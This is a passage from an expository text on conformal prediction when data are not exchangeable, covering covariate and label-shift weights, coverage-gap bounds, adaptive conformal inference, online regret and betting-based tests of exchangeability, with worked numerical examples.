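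*Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) studies the coverage that one particular calibration set gives. In its example, a subgroup makes up 0.05% of the calibration distribution but 1% of the test population, so its members get a weight of about 21. An earlier method keeps each calibration case with probability proportional to its weight, so that the remaining cases resemble the test population, and would keep about 480 of 10,000 cases. Pournaderi proves a bound for the weighted threshold that depends mainly on the average weight in the part of the test population where weights are largest. At 95% coverage, that part is 5% of the population and its average weight is 5.2, so 10,000 cases count as about 1,900. The subgroup is only 1% of test cases, so it can account for at most one of the five percentage points of misses allowed.

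Weights with no upper limit are not necessarily a problem. In *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift*, Pournaderi (2026) proves that the error of the weighted score distribution shrinks at the usual rate, halving with four times as much data, if and only if the average squared weight over the calibration distribution is finite. If it is infinite, the error can shrink much more slowly. For one family of very uneven weights, halving it takes about eight times as much data.

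### Label shift

Under label shift, the weight depends on the label and is w(y) = q(y)/p(y), where p(y) and q(y) are the frequencies of label y in the calibration and test distributions. Because the test point's label is unknown, Podkopaev and Ramdas compute a separate threshold for each candidate label, giving the test point the weight it would have if that candidate were correct. If the weights are known, coverage is at least 1 − α, by the same proof as for covariate shift.

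In practice the user has to estimate the new label frequencies, but can do so without new labels. Suppose complaints made up 20% of messages at calibration time, and the classifier predicts "complaint" for 90% of actual complaints and 5% of other messages. After the shift it predicts "complaint" for 56% of messages. If q is the new share of complaints, then 0.9q + 0.05(1 − q) = 0.56, so q = 0.6. Complaints get weight 0.6/0.2 = 3 and other messages get 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. With more than two labels, the same calculation uses the classifier's full table of predicted against actual labels.

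The calculation requires that every label in deployment also occurred in the labelled data, and that the classifier makes different predictions for different labels. If it treated complaints and other messages alike, its predictions would contain no information about the mix. The resulting guarantee is weaker, since Podkopaev and Ramdas prove coverage with estimated weights only in the limit of large samples and under a technical condition on the scores. On three-class wine-quality data, they found that the true weights brought coverage close to the target and the estimated ones left it slightly lower.

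Calibrating each label separately, as in the Mondrian method, needs no weights. Label shift leaves the distribution of inputs given the label unchanged, so the scores of complaints in deployment are exchangeable with those of complaints in the calibration data. Each label keeps its coverage whatever the mix of labels, and the guarantee is exact for finite samples. But the prediction sets tend to be larger, and because each label needs its own calibration data, the method is much less attractive for a thousand labels than for three.

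When neither option is practical, treating the change as a covariate shift can be a mistake. In the fever example, the share of patients with a fever rose from about 11% to 26%. An analyst without new diagnoses could reproduce that share by giving the old feverish patients more weight, but only 8% of those patients were infected, against 69% of the new feverish patients. The unlabelled data are consistent with both a covariate shift and an epidemic, so the analyst has to know from another source that an epidemic is under way.

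### Any joint distribution

Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*, observed that the weighted proof works under a weaker assumption than weighted exchangeability. Given an unordered bag of cases, the chance that a particular case came last is the total density of all orderings that end with it, divided by the total density of all orderings. This holds for any data with a joint density, and weighting the cases by these chances gives coverage of at least 1 − α.

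In the earlier weather example, suppose the bag for three days contains two dry days and one wet one. The orders dry-dry-wet and wet-dry-dry each have probability 0.045, and dry-wet-dry has probability 0.005. Given this bag, the wet day came last with probability 0.045/0.095, or 47%, instead of the 33% that exchangeability implies.

Prinster and colleagues acknowledge two obstacles. The calculation covers every ordering of the data, about 3.6 million for ten cases and 5 × 10¹⁹ for 21, and the user must know the joint density. Someone who knew the full density could calculate the new label's distribution directly and would hardly need conformal prediction. The theorem is useful mainly when the unknown parts of the density cancel and the known parts are simple.

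One such case is a system that chooses its own next data. Suppose a program proposes a protein, a laboratory measures it, and the program updates its model before proposing another. Each choice depends on all the earlier results, so the data are far from exchangeable. But the laboratory's measurement depends only on the protein, so its factor in the joint density is the same in every order and cancels from the weights. The remaining factor comes from the rule the program uses to draw proposals, which its operators know because they wrote it.

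The exact calculation still becomes too slow after a few rounds, so Prinster and colleagues account for only the most recent choices. They simulated the design of fluorescent proteins with a neural network, starting from 32 training and 32 calibration cases. Ordinary conformal prediction lost coverage, as did an older correction that accounts for only the latest choice. Versions of their method that accounted for the last three or four choices kept the target coverage in all ten rounds on both data sets. Their method also kept coverage over 70 rounds of active learning, in which the cases with the least certain predictions are chosen for labeling.

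In the protein task, some intervals were infinitely long because the program favoured a few candidates so strongly that the new case had most of the weight. A program that always picked the best candidate would usually get no usable intervals. Prinster and colleagues obtained finite intervals without losing coverage by limiting how strongly the program could favour its preferred candidates.

### What wrong weights cost

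Outside such systems, users rarely know the ratio of densities and must estimate the weights. Lihua Lei and Emmanuel Candès proved that using estimated weights lowers marginal coverage by at most half the weights' average absolute error. The average is over the calibration distribution, and the weights are scaled to average 1. Suppose the firm estimates that half of its messages now come by chat, while the true share is two thirds. It then uses weights of 1.5 for chat and 0.75 for other messages, instead of 2 and 0.5. The average error is 1/3 × 0.5 + 2/3 × 0.25 = 1/3. Half of that is 1/6, so the guarantee falls from 80% to about 63%.

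*Calibrated for Which Policy?* (2026), which concerns learned simulators whose users change how they act, contains a short proof of a similar bound. The proof starts from the fact that wrong weights are exactly right for some other population, here one with half its messages by chat. Coverage in the real population can be lower than in that one by at most the *total variation distance* between them, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. This is a worst case, and for the nine scores the wrong weights still give a threshold of 0.80, so the mistake has no effect.

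The bound helps only if the user knows how large the error could be. *Generalized Conformal Predictive Systems Under Distributional Shifts* (Jonkers and Ziegel, 2026) builds that uncertainty into the calibration by giving each weight a lower and an upper limit and computing the most cautious result that any weights within the limits would produce. For a threshold, the method uses the lower limits for scores at or below it and the upper limits for higher scores and the test point.

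When calibration data are scarce, small uncertainties in the weights can greatly change the prediction set. Suppose two thirds of messages come by chat and each weight is uncertain by 10% either way. For a new chat message, the nine calibration weights could add up to as little as 8.1, and the message's own weight could be as high as 2.2. The share of the total weight on scores up to 0.80 is then 8.1/10.3, or 79%, which is below the required 80%, so the set has to include every label. If the uncertainty is 5%, the share is just above 80% and the threshold stays at 0.80.

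Jonkers and Ziegel tested three versions of their method on simulated data with five inputs and a pure covariate shift, aiming for 90% coverage. Their method produces whole predictive distributions, and they derived intervals from these.

| Weights | Coverage of the three versions |
|---|---|
| None | 83%, 88%, 86% |
| True | 91%, 93%, 94% |
| Estimated | 91%, 93%, 94% |
| Estimated, with limits | 95%, 96%, 97% |

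Estimated weights did as well as the true ones in this simulation, so the extra caution from the limits was unnecessary. The weights were fairly easy to estimate because no input was more than nine times as likely to come from one source as from the other. Pournaderi shows that coverage can vary less with estimated weights than with the true ones if the calibration inputs are among the data used to estimate them. Jonkers and Ziegel recommend the plain estimated weights for routine forecasts and the limits as a measure of how uncertain the forecast is.

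The limits must contain all the true weights at the same time with the stated confidence. In these experiments, Jonkers and Ziegel took the limits from a fitted model of the shift, for which this holds only approximately in large samples. If the model has the wrong form, the limits can be wrong.

### Cases missing from the calibration data

Weighting can make rare cases count for more, but it can't make up for cases that are missing from the calibration data. Suppose the firm adds transcribed phone calls, which did not exist at calibration time. Their density in the calibration distribution is zero, so their weight is infinite and every prediction set for a call has to include all the labels. These sets don't narrow down the label, but the user can at least see that they are uninformative.

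Limiting the weights removes this warning. With the limits that Tibshirani and colleagues used, no weight can exceed 0.99/0.01 = 99. If 2,000 calibration messages have an average weight of 1, a phone call's share is at most 99/2,099, or 4.7%. At 90% coverage, the firm then gets a finite threshold for phone calls, computed entirely from emails and chat messages. The limits help prevent numerical accidents, but a user should check how often they take effect.

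The same problem appears gradually with high-dimensional inputs such as images and texts. A good classifier may distinguish nearly every test input from every calibration input, in which case the estimated weights of the calibration cases are close to zero and the test point gets almost all the weight. Tibshirani and colleagues suggest using knowledge of what caused the shift. If two populations differ only in ancestry, and ancestry affects life expectancy only through the genes, the user can weight by the ratio of ancestry frequencies instead of comparing the distributions of thousands of genetic measurements. A hospital could also calibrate for another hospital that discloses only what fraction of its patients have some sensitive characteristic, provided that patients with the same characteristic are alike in both hospitals.

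### A change in the labelling rule

Covariate-shift weights also assume that the same input still has the same distribution of labels. Suppose refund requests make up 15% of messages and the firm decides to start counting them as complaints. The classifier still rates them as questions, and its prediction sets for them contain only "question". If those sets were all correct before the decision, coverage falls by 15 percentage points. The messages have not changed, so a second classifier that compares old inputs with new ones finds no difference, and every weight stays at 1.

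The firm needs labels that follow the new rule, and more unlabelled data would not help. If it can describe the change precisely, it can relabel the old calibration messages and calibrate again. Otherwise, it has to use methods that need no density ratio, such as adjusting the threshold as errors come in.

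## Shifts of unknown form, coverage bounds and online correction

Density-ratio weights help only a user who knows what has changed. A firm may notice that this month's messages are different without being able to say how. Some methods for this situation bound how far the shift can reduce coverage, so their guarantee still applies to the probability that the next prediction set contains the right answer. Others adjust the error level each time the right answer becomes known, depending on whether the set contained it. They guarantee the share of correct sets over a long stream of cases, which is a much weaker guarantee for any single case.

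### A limit on the lost coverage

In *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, Barber and colleagues give each calibration case a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, chosen before anyone sees the data, and give the test point the weight 1. They compute the threshold from the shares of the total weight, as with density ratios. Let Z be the list of the n calibration cases followed by the test point, and let Zⁱ be the same list after the test point and case i have traded places. Then, for any joint distribution of the data,

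coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σ wᵢ·d(Z, Zⁱ) / (1 + Σ wᵢ),

where d is the total variation distance between the distributions of the two lists. The last term is a bound on the *coverage gap*, the amount by which coverage falls short of the target.

The distance d(Z, Zⁱ) measures how well the analyst from the earlier exchangeability check could tell the original list from the swapped one. If she is shown one of the two at random, with equal probability, the best possible strategy identifies it correctly with probability (1 + d)/2. For exchangeable data, d is zero for every case, so coverage is at least 1 − α whatever the weights. Wrong density-ratio weights, by contrast, can push coverage below 1 − α even if nothing has shifted.

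The proof extends the counting argument.

1. Draw one of the n + 1 cases at random, with probability equal to its share of the weight, and let it trade places with the test point. If the draw picks the test point itself, nothing moves.
2. If the prediction set misses the test point, then the test point's score is also above the weighted 1 − α quantile of the reordered list. This step works because no calibration case weighs more than the test point.
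3. In any list, the cases above that quantile carry at most a share α of the weight. If reordering left the distribution of the list unchanged, the place drawn in step 1 would hold such a case with probability at most α.
4. Reordering does change the distribution, but swapping case i changes the probability of any event by at most d(Z, Zⁱ). Averaging these distances over the draw gives the last term of the bound.

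The theorem requires no assumptions about the data, but the coverage gap it allows can be close to 1, in which case it guarantees almost nothing. The user also can't calculate the distances, since that would require knowing the distribution of the test point. The bound is mainly useful for choosing weights. A user who believes that recent cases resemble the next one more than old cases do should give the recent ones more weight, and doesn't need to know how fast the data are changing.

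The same result holds with distances between lists of scores instead of lists of cases, and the distances between scores are often much smaller. For example, if customers start writing in a new font colour and the classifier ignores colour, an analyst could detect any swap between old and new messages, but the scores would have the same distribution as before and coverage would not suffer.

The bound can also be small when the data as a whole are far from exchangeable. Barber and colleagues give the example of a series of zeros and ones in which the chance of a one alternates between 0.5 − ε and 0.5 + ε. In a long enough series the alternation is easy to detect, so the distribution of the series is far from any exchangeable one. But when ε is small, swapping two cases barely changes that distribution, and ordinary conformal prediction loses at most 4ε of coverage, or 4 percentage points for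 ε = 0.01.

### A change fifty messages ago

Suppose the firm has 500 calibration messages in order of arrival, and something changed just before the last 50. The 450 older messages may have nothing in common with the new one, so we set their distances to 1, the maximum. The last 50 come from the same distribution as the test point, so their distances are 0 if the messages are independent. With equal weights, the bound on the coverage gap is 450/501, or about 0.90, so a 90% target guarantees almost no coverage.

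If the weights instead shrink by a factor of 0.95 with each step into the past, the latest message has weight 0.95, the one before it 0.9025, and so on. The 500 weights add up to 19, of which the 450 old messages contribute about 1.46. The bound is 1.46/20, or about 0.07, and the guaranteed coverage is about 83%.

The drawback is that the threshold depends on much less data. The total weight, including the test point's, is 20 instead of 501. By the rule of thumb for effective sample size, the threshold is about as variable as one from 39 equally weighted cases. The test point's own share is 5%, so prediction sets built for 95% coverage contain every possible answer, however long the record is. The table gives these figures for other decay rates.

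| Weight lost per step | Bound on the coverage gap | Effective number of calibration cases | Test point's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 500 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 0.60 | 196 | 1% |
| 5% | 0.07 | 39 | 5% |
| 10% | 0.005 | 19 | 10% |

The last row has the best bound, but at 90% coverage its sets contain every answer. Setting all the weights to zero would remove the gap entirely, but the sets would again contain every answer. The firm also doesn't know that the change happened 50 messages ago, so choosing a decay means guessing how often changes happen. Barber and colleagues leave the best choice of weights as an open question.

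Most changes are milder than the worst case. Suppose the firm started counting refund requests as complaints, and these make up 15% of messages. The old and new distributions are then 0.15 apart. If cases are independent and the two distributions are a distance d apart, swapping an old case with the new one shifts the distribution of the whole dataset by at most 2d − d², which is 0.28 here. The bound on the loss of coverage falls to 0.25 with equal weights and to 0.02 with a decay of 5%.

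For gradual drift, Barber and colleagues assume that the distribution moves by at most ε per step. If the weights shrink by a factor r with each step back in time, the coverage gap is at most 2ε/(1 − r). When the distribution moves by 0.001 per message, this bound is 0.04 for r = 0.95, compared with 0.5 for equal weights on 500 messages.

The bound adds the gap to α, so the guarantee is weak when α is small. A gap of 0.07 raises the permitted miss rate from 10% to 17%, or from 1% to 8%, which is eight times what the user asked for. The bound also does not indicate the direction of the error. If predictions become harder over time, old scores are too low and the sets miss too often. If predictions become easier, the sets are larger than necessary.

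### Electricity and election data

Barber and colleagues tested decaying weights on electricity records from two Australian states, New South Wales and Victoria, for 1996 to 1999. A least-squares regression predicted electricity transfer between the states from the price and demand in each. They kept only the readings between 9 a.m. and noon, which left 3,444 time points, and used full conformal prediction with 90% target coverage and weights that shrank by 1% with each step back in time.

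They also tried giving recent cases more weight when fitting the regression, which full conformal prediction ordinarily forbids. To restore the guarantee, they swapped the test point with a randomly drawn case before training, as in the proof, so an old case may get the training weight of the newest one. For comparison, they repeated everything on a random shuffle of the same data, which is exchangeable by design.

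| Method | Coverage | Average width | Coverage, shuffled data | Average width, shuffled data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary full conformal | 85.2% | 0.565 | 89.9% | 0.639 |
| Decaying weights for the scores | 89.0% | 0.606 | 90.8% | 0.652 |
| Decaying weights for scores and training | 89.3% | 0.527 | 90.8% | 0.663 |

The ordinary method lost coverage during a long stretch in the middle of the record, when the flow between the states was noisier, and recovered afterwards. Its coverage in that stretch was therefore lower than its 85% average. Weighting the scores restored coverage but widened the intervals. Weighting the training data as well made the intervals narrower than the ordinary method's, because the regression then fitted current conditions better. On the shuffled data, the weights were unnecessary and widened the intervals slightly.

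In simulations with two abrupt changes, the ordinary method covered 83.5% of cases, while the fully weighted method covered 90.6% with intervals about 30% narrower. For a while after each change, the weighted method's coverage was too high because the regression had already adapted but the calibration scores still included large errors from before the change.

The election experiment, whose data had no time order, predicted how the number of Democratic votes for US president changed in each county between 2016 and 2020. The counties that report first on election night are not a random sample. To imitate this, Barber and colleagues used the 1,119 counties in the Eastern time zone as labelled data and the other 1,957 as test points. They gave more weight to counties that had resembled the test county in 2016 in features such as age, income and education, and set the strength of the weighting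 to give an effective sample size of 100.

| Method | Coverage with least squares | Coverage with quantile regression |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary full conformal | 74.3% | 78.2% |
| Weighted scores | 82.0% | 83.6% |
| Weighted scores and training | 84.0% | 83.5% |

The target was again 90%. Weighting recovered roughly half or more of the lost coverage but still left it 6 to 8 points short. The method treats counties with similar demographics as nearly exchangeable wherever they are, and the results suggest that this was only partly true. An analyst on election night would not yet have had the other counties' results, so they could not have known how large the remaining gap was.

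### Series whose dependence fades

Some series violate exchangeability without any drift, like the wet and dry days in the weather example. Suppose a forecast's errors come in similar spells, where each day's error is either large or small and matches the previous day's type with probability 0.9. The swap bound is weak for such a series. In the real series, a given day's error differs in type from both its neighbours with probability 0.01. Swapping it with the error of a distant day raises that probability to about 0.41. The distance between the real and swapped series is therefore at least 0.40 for nearly every swap, so the theorem can't guarantee more than about 50% coverage at a 90% target.

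Ordinary split conformal prediction loses little coverage on long stationary series whose dependence fades quickly enough. *Split Conformal Prediction and Non-Exchangeable Data*, a blog summary of a 2024 paper by Oliveira, Orenstein, Ramos and Romano, explains why. The paper's lower bound on coverage is 1 − α minus three penalties, all of which are small for such series. The first is the error in estimating the score distribution from dependent calibration data, the second is the probability that this error is larger than assumed, and the third is how far the test point is from an independent fresh draw.

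In the example with spells, the correlation between the error types of two days k days apart is 0.8ᵏ. Knowing the type of error on one day changes the probability of a large error ten days later by only 0.05, so a test point ten days after the calibration data is nearly an independent draw. Neighbouring calibration days are correlated too, so 900 of them estimate the share of large errors only about as precisely as 100 independent days would. A forecaster can therefore keep the ordinary method but needs far more calibration data.

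Dependence also makes misses cluster, so every set in a particular fortnight can miss even when each set has a 90% chance of being right over the series as a whole. Oliveira and colleagues therefore prove a separate result for the share of correct sets in one block of test cases, which requires the block to be long enough for its scores to be representative.

### Shifts of a bounded size

A user who expects a shift of unknown form could instead set a limit on its size and prepare for the worst shift within that limit. *Robust Validation* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) measures the size with an f-divergence, one of a family of measures based on the ratio of the new distribution's density to the old one's. The chi-squared divergence, for example, is half the average squared difference between that ratio and 1.

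They show that the worst case has a simple form. Suppose a threshold covers a share β of the calibration distribution. After a shift of chi-squared size at most ρ, it still covers at least

β − √(2ρβ(1 − β)).

To guarantee coverage of 1 − α, the user picks the β for which this expression equals 1 − α and uses the corresponding quantile of the calibration scores. This raises the threshold but leaves the model and the scores unchanged.

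The earlier rise in chat messages from one third to two thirds of the total is a shift of size 0.25. Some shifts of this size could reduce a threshold's coverage from 80% to about 52%. To guarantee 80% coverage against all of them, the firm has to set the threshold at roughly the 95th percentile of the scores instead of the 80th. If the firm knows that the change concerns chat messages, it can use weights and may need a much smaller increase, so the extra width comes from not knowing what changed.

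Aolaritei and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction under Levy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, limit the shift with two parameters, ε and ρ. *When Environments Shift* (2026), a paper on safe planning, explains that every case may change by up to a distance ε, and a share ρ of cases may change without limit. The method raises the quantile level by ρ, then adds the largest change in score that a perturbation of up to ε can cause. If the errors of a temperature forecast may each grow by up to 0.2 degrees and 3% of days may be arbitrarily bad, a 90% interval uses the 93rd percentile of past errors plus 0.2 degrees.

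These guarantees hold only if the true shift is within the chosen limit, which can't be verified from calibration data alone. For example, a hospital's patient records from this year are the same whether or not it buys a new scanner next year, so they are compatible with a shift of any size. Gibbs and Candès (2021) make this point in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* about the method of Cauchois and colleagues, where the user has no data to estimate the shift from.

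Past shifts can suggest a plausible limit on the size of future ones. Cauchois and colleagues develop ways to estimate such a limit and call their approach well-motivated "but still heuristic". A hospital could measure how much its scores changed from year to year over the last decade, but it would then be assuming that future changes resemble past ones. This is Hume's problem of induction again, applied to changes in the data rather than to the data themselves. Even careful repetition of a data collection procedure can produce a sizeable shift. Cauchois and colleagues cite two well-known image benchmarks for which other researchers built new test sets by following the original procedure, and error rates rose by 50 to 100%.

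### Correcting the error level as misses occur

All these bounds are useless if the shift can be arbitrarily large, sudden and unknown. For that case, *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) points to online methods, which offer a weaker guarantee. They suit a stream of cases where each correct answer becomes known before the next prediction.

The best known is adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced. The user keeps the target α but runs the ordinary method at a working error level αₜ that changes at every step t. After each prediction, errₜ is 1 if the set missed the correct answer and 0 if it did not, and the update is

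αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ).

The step size γ is a small positive number. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers the working level by 0.0045, which makes the next set larger, and a hit raises it by 0.0005. One miss cancels nine hits, so the level has no net change when one set in ten misses. If the level falls below 0, the set contains every answer, and if it rises above 1, the set is empty.

For any sequence of cases, including one that an adversary picks, the share of misses in the first T steps differs from α by at most

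(max{α₁, 1 − α₁} + γ) / (Tγ).

The proof is short. If the working level is below 0, the set contains every answer and can't miss, so the next update raises the level. If it is above 1, the set is empty and must miss, so the next update lowers it. The level therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ. The total change in the level after T steps is γ times the sum of the differences α − errₜ. This total is bounded, so the average difference is at most a constant divided by T in absolute value.

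If the working level also starts at 0.1, the bound is 0.905/(0.005 × T), which is 0.18 after 1,000 steps and 0.018 after 10,000. The guarantee allows a miss rate of up to 28% after 1,000 steps. Gibbs and Candès argue that the bound can't be much better without assuming a good starting level, because the early error depends on how far that level is from the one the data require.

A larger step size makes the bound smaller but the sets less stable. With γ = 0.05, the bound after 1,000 steps is 0.019, but three misses in a row take the working level from 0.1 to below 0, so the next set contains every possible answer. With γ = 0.005, it takes 23 misses in a row. Gibbs and Candès used 0.005 in their experiments. Their theory suggests larger steps for faster shifts, but a user who doesn't know how fast the data are shifting can't apply it directly.

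Gibbs and Candès tested the adaptive method on daily stock volatility, measured as the squared relative change in the opening price. A standard financial model, refitted on the last 1,250 trading days, made the predictions, and its errors over the same window served as calibration scores. A version that kept the error level fixed at 0.1 drifted far from 90% coverage, and for the mortgage company Fannie Mae it failed during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive version's coverage over any 500-day window stayed within the range expected from chance alone. The four stocks in the published charts are not a fair sample, because Gibbs and Candès picked them from twelve for the fixed version's clear failures. They report that the adaptive version did well on all twelve.

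Later versions mostly change how the level is updated. In *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), Gibbs and Candès tune the step size as the data arrive. Conformal PID borrows from the controllers that keep a heating system at a set temperature. These respond to the current error, the accumulated error and the direction the error is moving. The original update is a special case of conformal PID.

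### A long-run frequency is not a probability for the next case

The bound for adaptive conformal inference applies to the average miss rate over the whole stream, so coverage can still vary from day to day. Suppose the sets cover every case on weekdays and only 65% of cases at weekends, with equally many cases each day. Overall coverage is then 90%, but a set from a Saturday is much less reliable than one from a Tuesday. Gibbs and Candès also prove that coverage is close to the target at most steps, but only for small shifts and a simple form of prediction algorithm.

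Useless prediction sets can also easily meet the long-run guarantee. Like the random rule discussed earlier, a rule that ignores the input can do so. If it repeatedly returns every possible answer for nine cases and the empty set for the tenth, it misses exactly 10% of cases in the long run on any data.

Hallberg Szabadváry and Löfström (2024) point out in *Beyond Conformal Predictors* that the proof of the online update's coverage bound uses no property of conformal prediction. It needs only a predictor that returns every answer when the significance level is 0 or lower and no answers when it is 1 or higher. Between those levels, the sets could be completely random. Hallberg Szabadváry and Löfström recommend requiring at least that the sets are nested, so that a set at 99% confidence contains the one at 90%. Otherwise a diagnostic model could include "healthy" at 90% confidence and rule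 it out at 99%.

On data that are not exchangeable, a conformal predictor adds no guarantee of its own, so it is unclear whether calibration is still worth the effort. Hallberg Szabadváry and Löfström compared conformal predictors with simpler ones, using the same online update and a 10% error target for both. On handwritten digits, the simpler method included in its prediction set every digit that had enough votes among the nearest training images. On wine quality, it used the standard intervals of least-squares regression.

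| Data | Predictor | Miss rate | Size of the sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | conformal | 10.0% | 0.039 false labels per set |
| Handwritten digits | simpler | 9.2% | 0.051 false labels per set |
| Wine quality | conformal | 9.9% | average width 2.40 |
| Wine quality | simpler | 9.9% | average width 2.40 |

The conformal predictor was slightly more efficient on the digits. On the wines it was no better, except that it gave fewer infinite intervals (0.08% against 0.22%). It was also slower, because it had to recompute the score of every past case at each step. Two data sets are limited evidence, but the results fit the theory that once the update controls the miss rate, the quality of the sets depends on the predictor, and calibration is only one way to get a good predictor.

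The method also needs the correct answers promptly. If a hospital sees 20 patients a day and a diagnosis takes three months to confirm, about 1,800 patients receive prediction sets before the first miss can lead to a correction, and by then the conditions that caused the miss may have passed. Some answers may never arrive. If the hospital only learns the diagnoses of patients who come back, the update controls the miss rate among those patients, and the rate among the others may be quite different.

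### Regret at every step

Recent work tries to get a guarantee for each step without assuming exchangeability. In *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, Liang, Ren and Chen (2026) consider the probability, given all past data, that the next prediction set contains the true outcome. They define *regret* as the expected distance between this probability and 1 − α, summed over all T steps. A rule can't reduce regret by covering too much at some steps and too little at others, because distances in opposite directions no longer cancel.

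The cycle of nine full sets and one empty set has perfect long-run coverage, but its coverage is 10 points too high at nine steps out of ten and 90 points too low at the tenth. The average distance from the target is therefore 18 points per step, and it never shrinks. In the weekday example, the average distance is about 14 points. A small average regret, however, does imply that long-run coverage is close to the target.

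The algorithm of Liang and colleagues keeps one threshold for a while and counts misses. If the miss rate over any recent stretch differs too much from α, it treats the distribution as changed and starts again with fresh calibration data. If nothing seems to change, it updates the threshold at intervals that triple in length. They prove that, up to constants and logarithmic factors, the regret is at most √((N + 1)T) if the distribution of scores changes abruptly N times. They also prove that no method based on past scores can do better in the worst case.

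Leaving out the constants, the formula gives an achievable average distance from the target, over 10,000 steps, of about 0.014 if there is one change and about 0.10 if there are 100. If the distribution instead drifts smoothly, and the distances between consecutive score distributions add up to 1 over those steps, the average is about 0.06. Every method of this kind therefore fails if unknown shifts happen often enough, because it needs some number of misses to detect each change.

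These results require independent cases, which adaptive conformal inference does not, and they still need the true answers promptly. With the alarm thresholds used in the proof and α = 0.1, even 2,000 consecutive misses in a round that starts around step 1,000 would not set off the alarm. The algorithm would recover only at the end of the round, when it recomputes the conformal threshold anyway. The theorem therefore describes how regret grows on very long streams. A user with a few thousand cases would have to set a much more sensitive alarm and give up the proven bound.

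## Testing whether data are exchangeable

Once labelled cases come in from deployment, a user can test whether they are exchangeable with the calibration data. The permutation test described earlier does this for two finished batches. But a deployed model receives cases one after another, and repeating the test every month raises the chance of a false alarm. With a 5% false alarm rate per test, twelve independent tests produce at least one false alarm with probability 46%. Tests based on betting avoid this problem because they limit the chance of a false alarm over the whole monitoring period, however long it lasts.

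### A p-value for each new case

The bets are on *conformal p-values*, which compare each new score with the scores before it. Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021), in *Retrain or not retrain*, use a randomised version. In terms of nonconformity scores s₁, s₂, and so on, the p-value of case n is

pₙ = (number of scores above sₙ + θₙ × number of scores equal to sₙ) / n,

where both counts run over the first n cases, including case n itself, and θₙ is a random number between 0 and 1. A small p-value means that the new case fits the model's prediction worse than most earlier ones did.

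If the data are exchangeable and there are no ties, the newest of the n scores is equally likely to have any rank, so its p-value is equally likely to fall in any of n intervals of width 1/n. The random number θₙ spreads the p-value evenly within its interval, so the p-value is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

The p-values are also independent of one another. Three different scores can arrive in six orders. The second score has two possible ranks among the first two, and the third has three possible ranks among all three, for six combinations. Each order gives a different combination, so under exchangeability all six are equally likely, and the second score's rank gives no information about the third's. The same argument holds for any number of scores.

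For the p-values to be independent, each case must join the comparison group after its own p-value is computed. P-values computed against one fixed calibration set are not independent, because if that set happens to contain easy cases, the p-values all tend to be too small.

### Betting capital as evidence

As in Shafer and Vovk's game with the bag of tiles, a bettor who grows rich at fair odds has found evidence against exchangeability. Here she starts with a capital of 1 and bets on the p-values. Before seeing each p-value p, she picks a non-negative function f whose average over the interval from 0 to 1 is 1. Her capital is then multiplied by f(p). Under exchangeability, her expected capital after each bet equals her capital before it. A process with this property is a martingale, and a martingale that starts at 1 and never becomes negative is a *test martingale*.

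If the data are exchangeable and a bettor starts with capital 1, then by Ville's inequality the probability that her capital ever reaches c is at most 1/c, for any c above 1. For example, she has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100, even if she bets forever. This is because a bettor who stops on reaching 100 has an average final capital of at most 1, which would be impossible if she reached 100 with probability above 1%.

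Suppose that, after the message classifier's nine calibration scores, the bettor uses f(p) = 1.5 − p for five new messages. The bettor gains money when p-values are small, which happens when messages become harder.

| New message | Score | Higher scores so far | θ | p-value | Factor | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.60 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| 2nd | 0.90 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 1.48 | 2.00 |
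| 3rd | 0.28 | 6 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.95 | 1.90 |
| 4th | 0.70 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.22 | 1.28 | 2.43 |
| 5th | 0.85 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.10 | 1.40 | 3.40 |

A capital of 3.4 is weak evidence, since luck alone could produce it with a probability of up to 29%. At the same average growth, the capital would pass 100 at the 19th new message, but growth slows because the new messages join the comparison group. Even if every new message scored higher than all nine old ones, the p-values would spread over the range from 0 to 0.5 by the 9th new message and from 0 to 0.91 by the 90th, almost as they would for exchangeable data. If few cases precede a change, the bettor has only a short time to collect evidence of it.

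Someone testing exchangeability may not know whether the p-values will become too small or too large. Vovk and colleagues use a strategy called the Simple Jumper, which divides the betting capital among three accounts. Each new p-value p multiplies the first account by 1.5 − p, so it grows when p-values are small, and the second by 0.5 + p, so it grows when they are large. The third is not bet. At each step, the strategy also takes 1% of every account and divides the total equally among the three, so that it can switch bets later.

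### Why the test must discard information

The bettor sees only p-values. If she also saw the data, she could not win at all. *Testing exchangeability* (Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues, 2021) proves this for sequences of zeros and ones.

To see why, suppose she bets on the next toss of a coin, and each unit of capital becomes a units after heads and b units after tails. The hypothesis of exchangeability includes independent tosses with any chance p of heads, so the bet is allowed only if p·a + (1 − p)·b is at most 1 for every p. Values of p near 1 force a to be at most 1, and values near 0 force b to be at most 1, so her capital can never rise. The earlier tosses don't help, because for independent tosses with a given p, the chance of heads is p whatever came before. *Betting on Moments* (2026) gives the general result that a test martingale based on the full data is almost surely constant.

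A conformal p-value avoids the problem because it has the same uniform distribution under every exchangeable distribution, so a single set of odds is fair for all of them. Vovk calls this *The power of forgetting in statistical hypothesis testing* (2024). *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) explains the drawback, which is that the decision to stop may depend only on the information the test keeps. Raising an alarm when the capital reaches 100 satisfies this condition. But an analyst who reads the messages and uses them to choose when to report the capital can no longer treat that capital as valid evidence against exchangeability.

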